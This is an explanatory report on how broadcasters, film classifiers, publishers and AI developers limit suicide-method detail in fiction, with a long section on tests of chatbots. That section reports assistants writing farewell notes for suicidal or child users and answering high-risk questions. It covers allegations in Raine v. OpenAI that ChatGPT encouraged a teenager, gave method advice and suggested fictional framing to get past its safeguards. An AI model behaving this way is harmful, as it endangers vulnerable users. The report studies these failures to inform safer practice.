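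Suppose a broadcaster adapts the novel. A scene where the daughter learns how her father died might be acceptable if the story depends on what she discovers and the programme airs late, to viewers who know what it is about. A medically accurate sequence would be much harder to defend because the plot would work without it. In *Guidance Notes Section 2* (2017), Ofcom tells broadcasters to consider whether they can justify "detailed demonstrations". It accepts that causation is difficult to prove, but points to studies that found a short-lived increase in the use of methods shown on television.

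Ofcom's rule on suicide methods applies to drama as much as to documentaries, although Ofcom exempts fiction from some of its other rules. For example, programmes that demonstrate the occult must not give individuals life-changing advice, but films and dramas generally don't have to comply. The difference makes sense because few viewers would act on a fortune-teller's advice to another character, but a suicide method works the same way whether the person using it on screen is real or fictional.

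Samaritans' list of relevant codes includes a separate rule on dangerous behaviour that children could easily copy. Programmes made mainly for children need strong editorial justification to feature it, and other television programmes need editorial justification to show it before the 9 p.m. watershed.

The BBC must follow Ofcom's code and also has its own editorial guidelines. These call for great sensitivity in both drama and factual programmes, because a portrayal can make suicide seem possible, or even appropriate, to a vulnerable person. Producers must also refer plans to portray suicide to a senior editor, so someone other than the writer considers the scene before filming.

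Writers can tell a long story within these limits. In 2018 Aidan Connor, a popular character in the ITV soap opera *Coronation Street*, died by suicide. The programme did not show how he died, and the following episodes were about his family and friends.

Newspapers have more freedom. Under the code of the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which regulates most British newspapers, journalists should take care to avoid "excessive detail" about a method, which implies some detail is acceptable. Samaritans and others asked for a clause on suicide in 2006, after coverage they feared would lead to imitation.

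### Film ratings

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) rates films and videos in the UK. Its *Guide to Suicide and Self-harm* allows more detail as the minimum age rises.

| Rating | What the BBFC generally accepts |
|---|---|
| U and PG | Suicide is unlikely to be a suitable theme; stories about mental health should encourage people to seek help |
| 12A and 12 | Brief, discreet scenes without detail, which either put viewers off or end with the character safe |
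| 15 | More detail, but not frequent scenes, graphic depictions or any endorsement of suicide |
| 18 | More detailed portrayals, and films whose message about suicide is ambiguous or misleading |

The BBFC says it may intervene even at the 18 rating if a film promotes suicide or contains "particularly dangerous novel information". The second condition, like WHO's advice to journalists, singles out methods that the audience may not already know.

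The BBFC looks at what a film implies about suicide as well as how much it shows. *The Iron Claw* (2023) is about a family of professional wrestlers in which two brothers die by suicide. The BBFC rated it 15 because the suicide scenes were fairly brief and infrequent and contained no new information, though they were too detailed for a 12A. The BBFC says that romanticising suicide can require an 18 or even intervention, but it accepted a later sequence in which the dead brothers meet again in an idyllic afterlife as something a grieving brother imagines.

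Film classifiers sometimes disagree about a rating, and resolving the disagreement can involve more scrutiny of a single question than most novels get. The first BBFC team to watch *Words on Bathroom Walls*, about a teenager with schizophrenia who briefly has suicidal thoughts, was split. Senior staff favoured a 12A. The BBFC then showed the film to two panels, one of child-welfare experts and one of 15- to 21-year-olds, and both agreed with the 12A.

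The public seems to want film classifiers to take the subject seriously. The BBFC (2024) spoke to 12,000 people across the UK and reported that suicide and self-harm had become their second biggest concern about screen content, behind sexual violence.

But a rating only limits who can see a scene. It may protect a 14-year-old, but an adult who is thinking about suicide can watch an 18-rated film alone.

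### How Netflix came to cut a scene

*13 Reasons Why* was subject to both age ratings and cuts. The BBFC rated the series 18, partly because of the suicide scene, according to the Gazette's *New Zealand teens can only watch 13 Reason Why with an adult*. In New Zealand, the censor could no longer classify Netflix programmes before their release, so teenagers were already watching the series when officials began to review it. Less than a month after the release, officials created a new rating for it, RP18, which required anyone under 18 to watch with an adult.

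The Classification Office explained the decision in *13 Reasons Why* (2017). The office thought the scene of Hannah's death was so explicit about the method that it "could be considered instructional". It also objected that the series at times made her death look logical and unavoidable, and ignored the mental illness that often accompanies suicide.

The office saw merit in the series too, especially in how it dealt with sexual consent. Some of the young people who defended it had survived suicide attempts, and the office said their views deserved respect. It rejected an age limit of 16 because 16- and 17-year-olds are at greater risk of suicide. The office chose RP18 as a compromise, which let teenagers see a series about their own lives if an adult watched it with them. Netflix also had to put warnings on the series and on every episode.

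None of this changed the scene, which stayed in the series until July 2019. DW's *Netflix deletes suicide scene from popular show* reports that Netflix then removed it on the advice of medical experts, including Christine Moutier, chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention. The show's creator, Brian Yorkey, stood by his original aim of showing the horror of suicide so that nobody would want to copy it. But in a statement quoted in KQED's *Netflix cuts controversial suicide scene from 13 Reasons Why*, he said that no single scene mattered more than the life of the show, and that the edit would reduce any risk to especially vulnerable young viewers.

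*Statement from the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention* (2019) welcomed the edit and argued that the same material can create empathy in many viewers and make others feel worse. The foundation, which had been working with Netflix since the second season, worried most that a vulnerable viewer would identify with a character who struggles and then dies.

That reason for removing the scene is weaker than it may seem, because Hannah still dies in the edited version and viewers can still identify with her. But the edit was a reasonable precaution against showing the method in detail, and the series lost little, since viewers know from the start that she has died.

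Ofcom's rules did not apply to any of this because Netflix is based outside the UK. That is due to change under the Media Act 2024. In *Stronger protections for UK audiences under new content and accessibility standards* (2026), Ofcom proposed a code that would require streaming services with more than 500,000 UK users to have "exceptional editorial justification" for including explicit detail about novel or unusual suicide methods. The consultation closed in August 2026, and Ofcom planned to publish the final code before the end of the year.

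The proposed test for streaming services is stricter than the one for television, but it would apply only to explicit detail about new or rare methods, whereas broadcasters have to justify including any method. For everything else, a streaming service would have to adequately protect viewers from harm, mainly through clear information and warnings.

### Publishers and fiction websites

In the UK, books have no equivalent of Ofcom or the BBFC. No major English-language publisher seems to have published a rule on how much method detail a novel may contain. Some may have internal policies, but authors can't look them up before submitting a manuscript.

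Publishers rely on people instead. An editor may question a passage, or the publisher may hire a sensitivity reader, who checks the manuscript against their own experience of its subject. Some books carry a content note at the front. Authors and publishers can also ask Samaritans for advice, but they don't have to follow it.

Hanya Yanagihara's *A Little Life* (2015) repeatedly depicts its main character's self-harm. Yanagihara has said that she and her editor fought over how much a reader could take. She wanted the book to feel excessive, and she won the argument. The book became a bestseller.

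Many publishing contracts include a clause in which the author promises that no recipe, formula or instruction in the book will injure someone who follows it. Publishers presumably had cookbooks and manuals in mind, but the wording would also cover a novel with a medically accurate account of a suicide.

Websites where people post their own fiction have no editor to question how a story handles method. Archive of Our Own, a large non-profit archive of fan fiction, doesn't review stories before they appear or remove them for being offensive. Writers must either choose from a short list of warnings, which includes graphic violence and the death of a major character, or say they have chosen not to warn. The list has no separate warning for suicide, though writers often add a tag for it. Wattpad, a commercial site with many teenage users, is stricter. It prohibits stories that promote suicide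 or self-harm and expects writers to label graphic depictions as mature.

### Laws on how-to books

Some countries restrict suicide manuals. In France, a manual published in 1982 caused a long public controversy, and parliament responded with a law in December 1987. The law made it a crime to provoke another person's suicide, or to advertise or promote products, objects or methods recommended as ways to die. A novelist who describes a method is not recommending it, so the law would rarely apply to fiction, even if a reader could learn the same method from it.

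Before that law existed, a French court had convicted one of the book's authors for failing to help a person in danger. The case concerned his correspondence with a reader who later died, rather than the book itself. An author can't know who will buy a book but has at least some information about a reader whose letter they answer.

Australia has restricted both online material and books. Since 2006, it has been an offence to use the internet or telephone to distribute material that promotes or gives instructions for a suicide method, if the sender intends someone to use it for suicide. A novelist posting a chapter would not normally intend that.

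In 2007, Australia's Classification Review Board effectively banned a how-to book about voluntary euthanasia. Suicide is not a crime in Australia, so the board based its decision on the book's instruction in other crimes. New Zealand also banned the book, but in 2008 it allowed a sealed, adults-only edition once specific passages had been removed.

### Three novels with little procedure

Novelists wrote about suicide long before anyone gave them guidelines, and several of the best-known examples contain very little procedure.

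In Leo Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* (1878), several chapters cover Anna's last day, and most of them follow her thoughts as she travels across Moscow, increasingly sure that everyone she sees hates everyone else. The death takes only a few lines, during which she is horrified by what she is doing and wants to undo it. Tolstoy ends with the image of a candle that flares up, lights everything that had been dark to her, and goes out. Under modern guidance, the detail would probably be less of a problem than the omen early in the book, which makes her death seem fated.

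In *Mrs Dalloway* (1925), Virginia Woolf describes the death of Septimus Warren Smith, a traumatised veteran, in only a few sentences. She conveys much of its significance through Clarissa Dalloway, who never met him and knows almost nothing about his death. Clarissa hears of it from guests at her party that evening, then goes into another room and thinks about what it means for her own life.

Judith Guest's *Ordinary People* (1976) starts after 17-year-old Conrad Jarrett's suicide attempt. He has come home from a psychiatric hospital to parents who can barely talk about what happened. The novel is about whether he can recover, with the help of a therapist, and whether the family can survive.

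These examples show that a writer can treat suicide seriously with very little detail about the method, though they don't prove that no story ever needs more. The chapter about the schoolteacher could follow any of the three by staying with his thoughts, moving to someone who hears the news, or beginning after he has survived.

### Writers who leave steps out or change them

Thriller writers have a similar problem with bombs and drugs, and some deliberately get the instructions wrong. Tom Clancy's *The Sum of All Fears* (1991) is about terrorists who build a nuclear weapon. In an afterword, Clancy said he had changed some technical details to make them less useful. He did it to ease his conscience, he said, but doubted it would make any difference because the information was already available.

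The makers of the television series *Breaking Bad*, about a chemistry teacher who manufactures drugs, took similar care. Donna Nelson, a chemist who advised them, has said they did not want the programme to work as a recipe. Viewers believe in the teacher's skill because of how he talks and how other characters react to him, and few could check his chemistry.

Not every writer approves of altering dangerous details. Chuck Palahniuk said he had researched the recipes for explosives in his novel *Fight Club* (1996) to make sure they worked, and was annoyed that the film changed an ingredient in each one. Frederick Forsyth's *The Day of the Jackal* (1971) included a real way of obtaining a false passport. Criminals used the same method for decades before the British authorities closed the loophole.

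Leaving steps out is safer than changing them when the subject is suicide. A false recipe for a bomb probably won't work, but a person who follows a false account of a suicide method may still die or be seriously injured. A false account could also make a method seem easier or less painful than it is.

A novelist who leaves out the method also avoids mistakes about it that a doctor could notice. The doctor can still check the details around it, such as how a paramedic speaks to the family or how long an inquest takes.

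### The case for being explicit

Nic Sheff, one of the writers of *13 Reasons Why*, drew on his own experience to make the same argument as Yorkey for the explicit scene. In *Vanity Fair* in 2017, he wrote that he had once been close to suicide and stopped because he remembered another person's account of how terrible her attempt had been. He thought that hiding the reality from viewers would have been irresponsible.

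The argument is serious, and it fits what some hospital patients told Biddle and colleagues about being put off by what they read. But Sheff was remembering the account a survivor gave him of her suffering, which is different from watching a character die.

A scene can show fear, pain, regret and the shock of whoever finds the body without showing how to repeat the act. But a writer who describes physical pain exactly will often reveal what caused it. A writer who follows the strictest guidance may end up with a death that looks quiet and painless, which is also misleading and may be dangerous. These problems are a better argument for letting a writer name a method than for letting her explain it.

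Other writers want to be explicit because they are describing their own lives. Sylvia Plath based *The Bell Jar* (1963) on her own breakdown, suicide attempt and treatment in 1953. The novel is frank about Esther Greenwood's suicidal thinking, and its central image is of being trapped under glass, breathing the same stale air. Esther survives, and the glass has lifted by the end, though she fears it could come down again. Readers who have felt the same way may recognise themselves in such a book, as some young people did in *13 Reasons Why*, and a version that avoided the subject would not help them.

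That kind of writing is valuable mostly for its account of a state of mind, which nobody else could have supplied. Writers who have survived an attempt rarely need to be told how people attempt suicide. They are also more likely than most people to die by suicide later, so new method detail could be especially dangerous for them.

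## What have AI assistants done with such requests?

In tests, recent AI assistants almost never encourage suicide, but most will write fiction about it for a user who appears to be suicidal, and some will help with a farewell note. There is less evidence on how often users get details about methods by presenting a request as fiction. Most of it comes from research on older models and from a lawsuit over the death of a 16-year-old boy.

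### Transluce's simulated users

The largest independent test so far is by Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. In August 2026 it published an evaluation based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The chatbots were 77 variants of models released since May 2024 by eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

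Transluce created 157 simulated users for these conversations. If it spread the conversations evenly, each user had about four conversations with each model, each about 20 messages long. Automated judges scored the models' replies for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest are exploratory and it is less clear whether they do harm.

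The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they encouraged users to turn to other people for support more often than earlier models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 did.

The results for creative writing were less reassuring. Recent models would still write fiction about suicide when details in the conversation suggested it might be about the user's own death. In the few conversations where they helped someone prepare to die, they often helped in similar ways, such as by helping to write farewell notes to loved ones. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), most of the models were too willing to help with such requests even when the user's distress should have been clear.

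Transluce's explanation is that the models treat the user's situation as a practical task. Suppose the person who wants the chapter about the schoolteacher is a teacher herself. Early in the conversation, she mentions that she has a daughter and has stopped sleeping. Twenty messages later, she asks for the scene in which the character's daughter gets the phone call. The request looks ordinary on its own, and an assistant would see a reason for concern only if it connected the request with what she said earlier.

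Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios about a similar case outside the evaluation, in which a friend showed her fiction about suicide that Claude had been writing for the friend. The fiction included a prediction of how Schwettmann herself might react, which makes it hard to regard as only a story.

Still, novelists often borrow from their own lives, as Sylvia Plath did, so a resemblance between the writer and the character doesn't prove that the writer is at risk. Transluce calls this kind of creative writing a grey area, and that seems right. A story about suicide may contain no method detail. Writing about one's own death might help one person understand a feeling and help another rehearse a plan, and the evaluation can't show which is more common. A model may therefore write such stories often without often causing harm.

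Writing farewell notes is harder to defend. The notes contain no method detail either, but a suicidal person could use one as it stands. A suicidal father, for example, could leave his own daughter the letter that the schoolteacher writes in the novel.

### Support and harm in the same reply

Transluce also found that models increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour in a single reply. According to Axios, a reply may contain advice to seek support, followed by the story, the farewell note or whatever else the user asked for. Older models were more likely to supply the material without any expression of concern, so this is a limited improvement.

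One reassuring figure can also hide a problem. In an invented example, researchers score 100 replies to users who are clearly suicidal and have asked for a farewell note. They find that 90 replies recommend a crisis line and 40 supply the note, so at least 30 do both. The developer could truthfully report that its model recommends a crisis line 90% of the time, and could raise that figure to 100% while the model still supplied just as many notes.

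Recommending a helpline may help some people, but it doesn't make method detail safe in a chatbot's reply any more than it does in a film.

The apps that most people use don't seem to solve this problem. Most evaluators test models through an API, the interface that software developers use to build products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the API with their consumer apps. The apps showed banners with crisis resources, but otherwise they were not generally safer than the API.

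### What simulated users can't show

Simulation lets researchers test every model with the same user, which is impossible with real people, and do so without exposing anyone in crisis to a bad reply. To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns from them, but not the conversations themselves.

But Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, so its results don't show how often assistants mishandle such requests in everyday use. Because the users are simulated, the evaluation also can't show how reading a story would affect a person. Clinicians have to judge that from what the models write.

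A bigger limitation for fiction is that all the simulated users were in crisis. A model that refused to write any story about suicide would score very well on the creative writing measure but be useless to the novelist. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying for its grants, advises them to count unnecessary refusals as failures, as well as harmful replies. A fair test of fictional frames would therefore need pairs of users who make the same request, one at risk and the other simply writing a book. The best model would treat the two most differently when the conversation gave it reason to. When the conversation gave no such reason, it would give neither user anything dangerous.

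Transluce also relied on companies whose models it was testing. It signed legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and has published a template of the agreements and a detailed account of the conditions it worked under. It has also released the transcripts and the judges' scores, so other researchers can check whether they would score a story the same way.

### Tests by clinicians

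In other tests, clinicians write the scenarios or play the users. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark by the company Mpathic that scores chatbots on extended conversations with trained psychologists rather than on single prompts. Licensed clinicians wrote the scenarios, which include both open expressions of risk and hints of it. The models had more trouble with the hints. Mpathic has a commercial interest in the subject, since leading AI companies pay it to help improve how their models handle such conversations.

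Models' difficulty with hints matters when a request is framed as fiction, because a suicidal person who asks about a character may give no other sign of distress. A model can be very good at recognising open statements of intent and still miss this person.

Recognising risk doesn't guarantee a good response either. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research for *TIME* that found chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to help. Transluce's finding that newer models do more to connect people with support is compatible with this, because a model can improve and still fail often.

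At least one model also becomes more distant as the risk grows. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) tested an openly available model, OLMo-2-32b, in conversations of several turns. The more signs of suicidal thinking the user gave, the less likely the model was to invite them to keep talking. This is the opposite of good clinical practice, and the researchers warn that it could leave people feeling dismissed or abandoned. They tested only one model, fairly small by current standards, so leading assistants may behave differently.

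The result is still a reason to be careful with refusals. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that an assistant may harm someone in crisis by cutting off the conversation and so abandoning them. If the novelist is at risk and the assistant flatly refuses her request, she doesn't get the method detail, but she may lose the one conversation in which she had come close to saying how she felt.

Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* presents the harshest assessment, from a clinician-developed study that tested six widely used models on disclosures of suicidal thoughts, domestic violence and abuse. The researchers concluded that none of the models met basic clinical standards for responding to a crisis. The models included Grok 3, which is now several generations old. The researchers judged the models by what a clinician would do, such as following up urgently, and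 people disagree about whether a general-purpose assistant should be held to that standard. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, AI companies have no shared definition of an appropriate response and have mostly worked on the problem separately, partly because of competition and legal worries.

### A test with simulated children

The most critical recent findings are about children. In November 2026 an advocacy group, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, published a test in which researchers used ChatGPT while posing as children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) summarises the group's announcement. The group classed 41% of the responses as harmful, and 82% when the researchers used simple ways around the safeguards. ChatGPT also wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old. OpenAI has promised to notify parents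 when a child seems to be in crisis, but the group said this almost never happened in its test.

These figures differ greatly from Transluce's finding that newer models almost never facilitate suicide, but the two tests measured different things. The advocacy group counted several kinds of harmful response, including some about eating disorders, and its percentages depend heavily on which questions it asked. The 82% figure also doesn't separate fictional framing from other ways of getting around the safeguards. The group and Transluce do agree about farewell letters, and their agreement is more persuasive because they worked separately and used different methods.

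### Direct answers in 2025

The best-known test before these evaluations came from Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and colleagues, who published it in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. They wrote 30 questions about suicide that a person might ask a chatbot. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, they then asked 13 psychiatrists and psychologists to rate, on a five-point scale, the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. They used the average ratings to sort the questions into five categories, from very low to very high risk. Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, which produced 9,000 responses.

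HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that ChatGPT and Claude always answered very-low-risk questions directly, and that none of the three chatbots ever directly answered a very-high-risk question. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the risk levels in the middle.

The most worrying result was in the second-highest risk category, where ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. It was also reluctant to answer some harmless questions directly, including one about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. A stricter filter on all questions would have fixed the unsafe answers but made ChatGPT more reluctant to answer harmless questions.

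McBain and colleagues asked their questions plainly and one at a time, so their results don't show how a fictional framing would have changed the chatbots' answers. Other research in 2025 found that academic or hypothetical framing could weaken chatbots' safeguards.

PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* describes a test that year in which ChatGPT also wrote suicide notes and poems about self-harm for researchers. Nearly half the time, it then offered further information on the subject. This is a particular problem for fiction, because an assistant that adds more than was requested could put method detail into a scene when the writer had asked only for atmosphere.

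All of these results describe models that developers have since replaced, so they are useful mainly as a record of what went wrong. Transluce's comparison suggests that developers have fixed some of the problems.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who had died by suicide that April at 16. According to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him advice about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents what he was thinking.

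The complaint also alleges that Adam presented some of his requests as material for a story, and that ChatGPT had suggested doing so.

OpenAI responded in court in November 2025, calling the death tragic but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid users to get around its safeguards, and that the complaint had quoted his chats selectively. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had designed it to work.

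Both accounts are claims by parties to a lawsuit, not court findings. They also conflict less than they seem to, because ChatGPT could have told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and still have given him what the family says it did. Transluce later found a similar mix of support and harmful material within single replies.

If the allegation about fiction is true, Adam got the fictional frame from ChatGPT, so his use of it was no evidence of why he was asking. The same would apply to any assistant that tells people which explanation it will accept. A user who mentions a novel unprompted is at least somewhat more likely to be writing one, but once the assistant has suggested that explanation, anyone who wants the information can repeat it. The allegation would also weaken OpenAI's argument that Adam got around the safeguards, because it is hard to blame a user for following the product's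 own suggestion.

If Adam came up with the fictional frame himself, ChatGPT would still have had only his word that he was writing a story.

The case can't show how often this happens, and we can't assume the chats fully explain Adam's death, because suicide rarely has a single cause. A court can more easily establish what ChatGPT wrote than what would have happened if it had written something else.

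Several more families have sued since, some US states have brought their own cases, and OpenAI has strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards around suicide and self-harm.

### How many people talk to assistants about suicide?

Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) quotes a *PC Magazine* headline saying that over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week. This fits OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users, since 0.15% of 670 million users would be about a million people. But the headline is a loose description of the estimate, because OpenAI counted only conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many people talk about suicide without showing these signs, for example because they are grieving or writing an essay.

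Young people in particular often turn to chatbots for support. Mock and Parham (2026), in *Child AI Safety*, cite a RAND finding that nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice, an increase of more than 40% in a year. A few months earlier, Saltz and Leibowicz put the figure for American adolescents at up to one in eight. The two estimates cover different ages, but growth that large would account for most of the gap.

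These conversations aren't all dangerous. Speaking of Suicide reports that some people say ChatGPT saved their lives, and it describes chatbots as an opportunity to reach people who would never go to a professional. Someone who can't yet talk about their own suicidal thoughts might find it easier to begin with a character's.

None of these figures measures what share of fiction-framed requests come from people at risk. Transluce has released a dataset on how real users talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, which may help researchers estimate that share. Researchers would still be somewhat uncertain even with complete chat logs, because people don't always give their real reason for asking.

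The share of these requests that comes from people at risk of suicide depends partly on how much more likely they are than other users to ask. For a rough calculation, suppose that 1% of an assistant's users are at risk, and that they are eight times as likely as other users to ask how a character would die. The figure of eight is borrowed from the British research on people with a history of self-harm who searched online for methods. About 7% of the requests would then come from people at risk. If they were no more likely than anyone else to ask, the share would be 1%. Nearly all the requests would come from people who were not at risk in either case, but out of every 100,000 requests, between 1,000 and 7,500 would come from people who were.

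## What do developers' rules and the law say about fiction?

OpenAI's published rules allow ChatGPT to write about a suicide for an adult novelist but forbid it to give instructions for suicide, even for a story. Other large developers have similar rules on instructions, but several have published nothing specific about fiction. The rules are stricter for teenagers. The laws most directly relevant to chatbots and suicide make no clear exception for fiction.

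### OpenAI's rules for adults

Three weeks after the Raine family sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set out the company's position in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). He wrote that ChatGPT should not provide instructions for suicide by default, but that it should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. He presented this as a hard case of treating adults like adults.

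His statement can be read in two ways. Just before it, he gave the easier example of flirtatious conversation, which ChatGPT avoids by default but should provide if an adult asks. If the same rule applied to suicide instructions, the novelist could get them by mentioning her novel. On the other reading, ChatGPT would help her write the story without giving her the instructions.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, supports the second reading. The October 2025 version states that "the assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm." This is a root rule, the Spec's highest level of authority, so neither users nor the developers who build on OpenAI's models can override it. A separate root rule bars "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that could harm people. OpenAI allows no exceptions for context apart from limited work on text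 the user supplied, and it gives informational and historical purposes as examples of reasons that don't count. OpenAI doesn't list fiction, but the wording is broad enough to include it.

An artistic purpose does matter elsewhere in the Spec. For instance, models may produce extreme gore in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". The chapter about the schoolteacher wouldn't normally need that exception, because none of these rules forbids depicting suicide without gore or encouragement. For adults, then, OpenAI bars instructions and encouragement but not depiction.

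OpenAI's rules are less clear about whether ChatGPT may name the method. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, OpenAI wants a neutral, factual answer without step-by-step detail, which might permit a one-word mention. But if the context strongly suggests that a user's life is at risk, the model should respond supportively, even if the user has never mentioned suicidal intent. A novelist who had talked about her own despair should therefore get a different response from one who had only discussed her plot, though the rule doesn't specify whether the model should stop writing the story.

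The model may also lose the context it needs. According to the December 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, ChatGPT drops part of a conversation that is too long to process and keeps the newest and most relevant parts. If the novelist mentioned her despair early on and then spent hours revising chapters, that message might be gone by the time she asked about the teacher's death.

If the writer has already written the method detail herself, a model may be able to help with some edits. OpenAI's Model Spec lets models translate text a user has pasted in, or fix its grammar, even if they would not have written it, because the user already has the information. But they must not fill in missing parts or correct dangerous instructions, so they could not check her account for medical mistakes. Even copy-editing is doubtful, because the exception covers content that the Spec classes as restricted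 or sensitive, and the self-harm rule is in a different part of the document.

OpenAI updated the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe new guidance on teenagers and some other subjects, but no change to the adult rules on self-harm. The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and OpenAI acknowledged in the December edition that the models people were using did not yet fully follow it.

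### Stories by teenagers

Altman announced a much broader restriction for users under 18, saying OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with them "even in a creative writing setting". Taken literally, this would stop ChatGPT from helping a 16-year-old with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. It would also stop ChatGPT from talking to a teenager about their own suicidal thoughts, which can't have been the intention.

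The Under-18 Principles, which OpenAI added to the Spec three months later, seem narrower. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes safeguards that make the model more cautious in conversations about suicide, self-harm and other risky subjects, which implies that the model is allowed to have them. The company's release notes add that the model should refuse to take part in self-harm, and in sexualised or violent immersive role-play.

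Knutsson (2025) reported in *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain* that the restrictions on teenagers apply even when a prompt is framed as fictional, historical or educational. But they don't ban every story about suicide. An assistant would refuse to help a teenager write about a friend's funeral under Altman's statement, but might help, with care, under the later principles.

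OpenAI says the principles are consistent with its Teen Safety Blueprint, a set of protections it wants the whole industry to adopt. In August 2026 it built them into a separate version of its chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promises safeguards on self-harm and graphic content that still let teenagers learn and create. The company has also begun publishing tests of how its models handle difficult requests from under-18s, including those about self-harm.

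In March 2026 OpenAI released ready-made policies that outside developers could use to filter content for teenagers. The six areas listed in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) include violent role-play and dangerous activities, but not suicide or self-harm. OpenAI called the policies a starting point, and a company making a story-writing app for teenagers would have to add its own rule on suicide and self-harm.

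### What other developers allow

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats creative work as valuable but tells Claude to weigh that value against the chance that someone will use the information to do harm. It also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response for the whole group. For the novelist's second request, that group would include some people at risk. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits using Claude to promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm. The consumer app is for adults only, and Anthropic closes accounts it finds belong to minors.

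Google's guidelines for the Gemini app rule out instructions for suicide and self-harm. They also rule out gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional, so a very graphic death scene could break them even if it contained no instructions. Google's general policy on prohibited uses of its AI allows exceptions for artistic, educational, documentary and scientific purposes. It doesn't specify whether an artistic purpose could justify suicide instructions, though the Gemini guidelines suggest it couldn't.

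Meta's licence terms for its open Llama models prohibit using them to assist suicide or self-harm, with no exception for fiction. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta said in 2025 it would train its own chatbots to avoid discussions that describe harming oneself when the user is a minor. This would seem to cover a scene in which a character injures herself.

xAI, which makes Grok, prohibited using its products to seriously harm human life, including the user's own, in its 2025 acceptable use policy. That rule would cover someone seeking instructions for their own death, but the policy gave no guidance on what Grok should write for a novelist.

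Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, has taken the strictest position. The company told reporters in 2024 that it allowed neither the promotion nor the depiction of suicide or self-harm. In November 2025 it closed open-ended chats to under-18s and offered them interactive stories instead. A ban on depiction is a severe limit for a service built on fiction. One possible reason for it is that a user who has spent months talking to a character may react much more strongly to that character's death than to a death in a novel.

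| Developer | Depiction for adults | Method detail for adults | Depiction for minors | Does the rule mention fiction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed | Barred | Restricted; Altman announced a complete bar | Yes |
| Anthropic | Left to Claude's judgement | Barred as facilitating suicide | Consumer app closed to minors | Yes, as creative work |
| Google | No specific bar, except on gratuitous violence | Barred | Extra safeguards for teenagers | Yes, in the rule on violence and the artistic exception |
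| Meta | No specific rule | Barred as assisting suicide | Models should avoid descriptions of self-harm | No |
| xAI | No specific rule | Covered only by a general ban on serious harm | No specific rule | Not in connection with suicide |
| Character.AI | Barred | Barred | Barred | Applies to a service built on fiction |

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The draft is mainly about keeping humans in control of AI. Microsoft was not yet using it in training, so it does not currently determine how a model would answer the novelist.

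Nearly all these developers withhold method detail from adults, and none has published an exception for novelists. They differ more on whether fiction can depict suicide and self-harm, where the public-health guidance gives writers the most freedom.

### What happens when ChatGPT gets someone's age wrong

Under OpenAI's rules, the help a writer gets with a story about suicide depends heavily on whether the company thinks the writer is an adult. ChatGPT users can give their age, and OpenAI also estimates it from how they use the product. According to the December Spec, the system can then instruct the model to follow the Under-18 Principles in a particular conversation. OpenAI can vary some rules by age, but the root rules apply to everyone.

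If the system mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager might get a story about a suicide, but the root rule would still bar instructions. The teenager would also lose the other protections for teenagers, including safety notifications to a parent with a linked account.

An adult mistaken for a teenager might not get the chapter at all. OpenAI uses the under-18 version whenever it is unsure of someone's age, and gives adults ways to prove theirs. In some countries or cases, they may have to show identification. Altman acknowledged that this was a loss of privacy but considered it worthwhile. A writer drawing on her own suicidal thoughts may be especially reluctant to identify herself.

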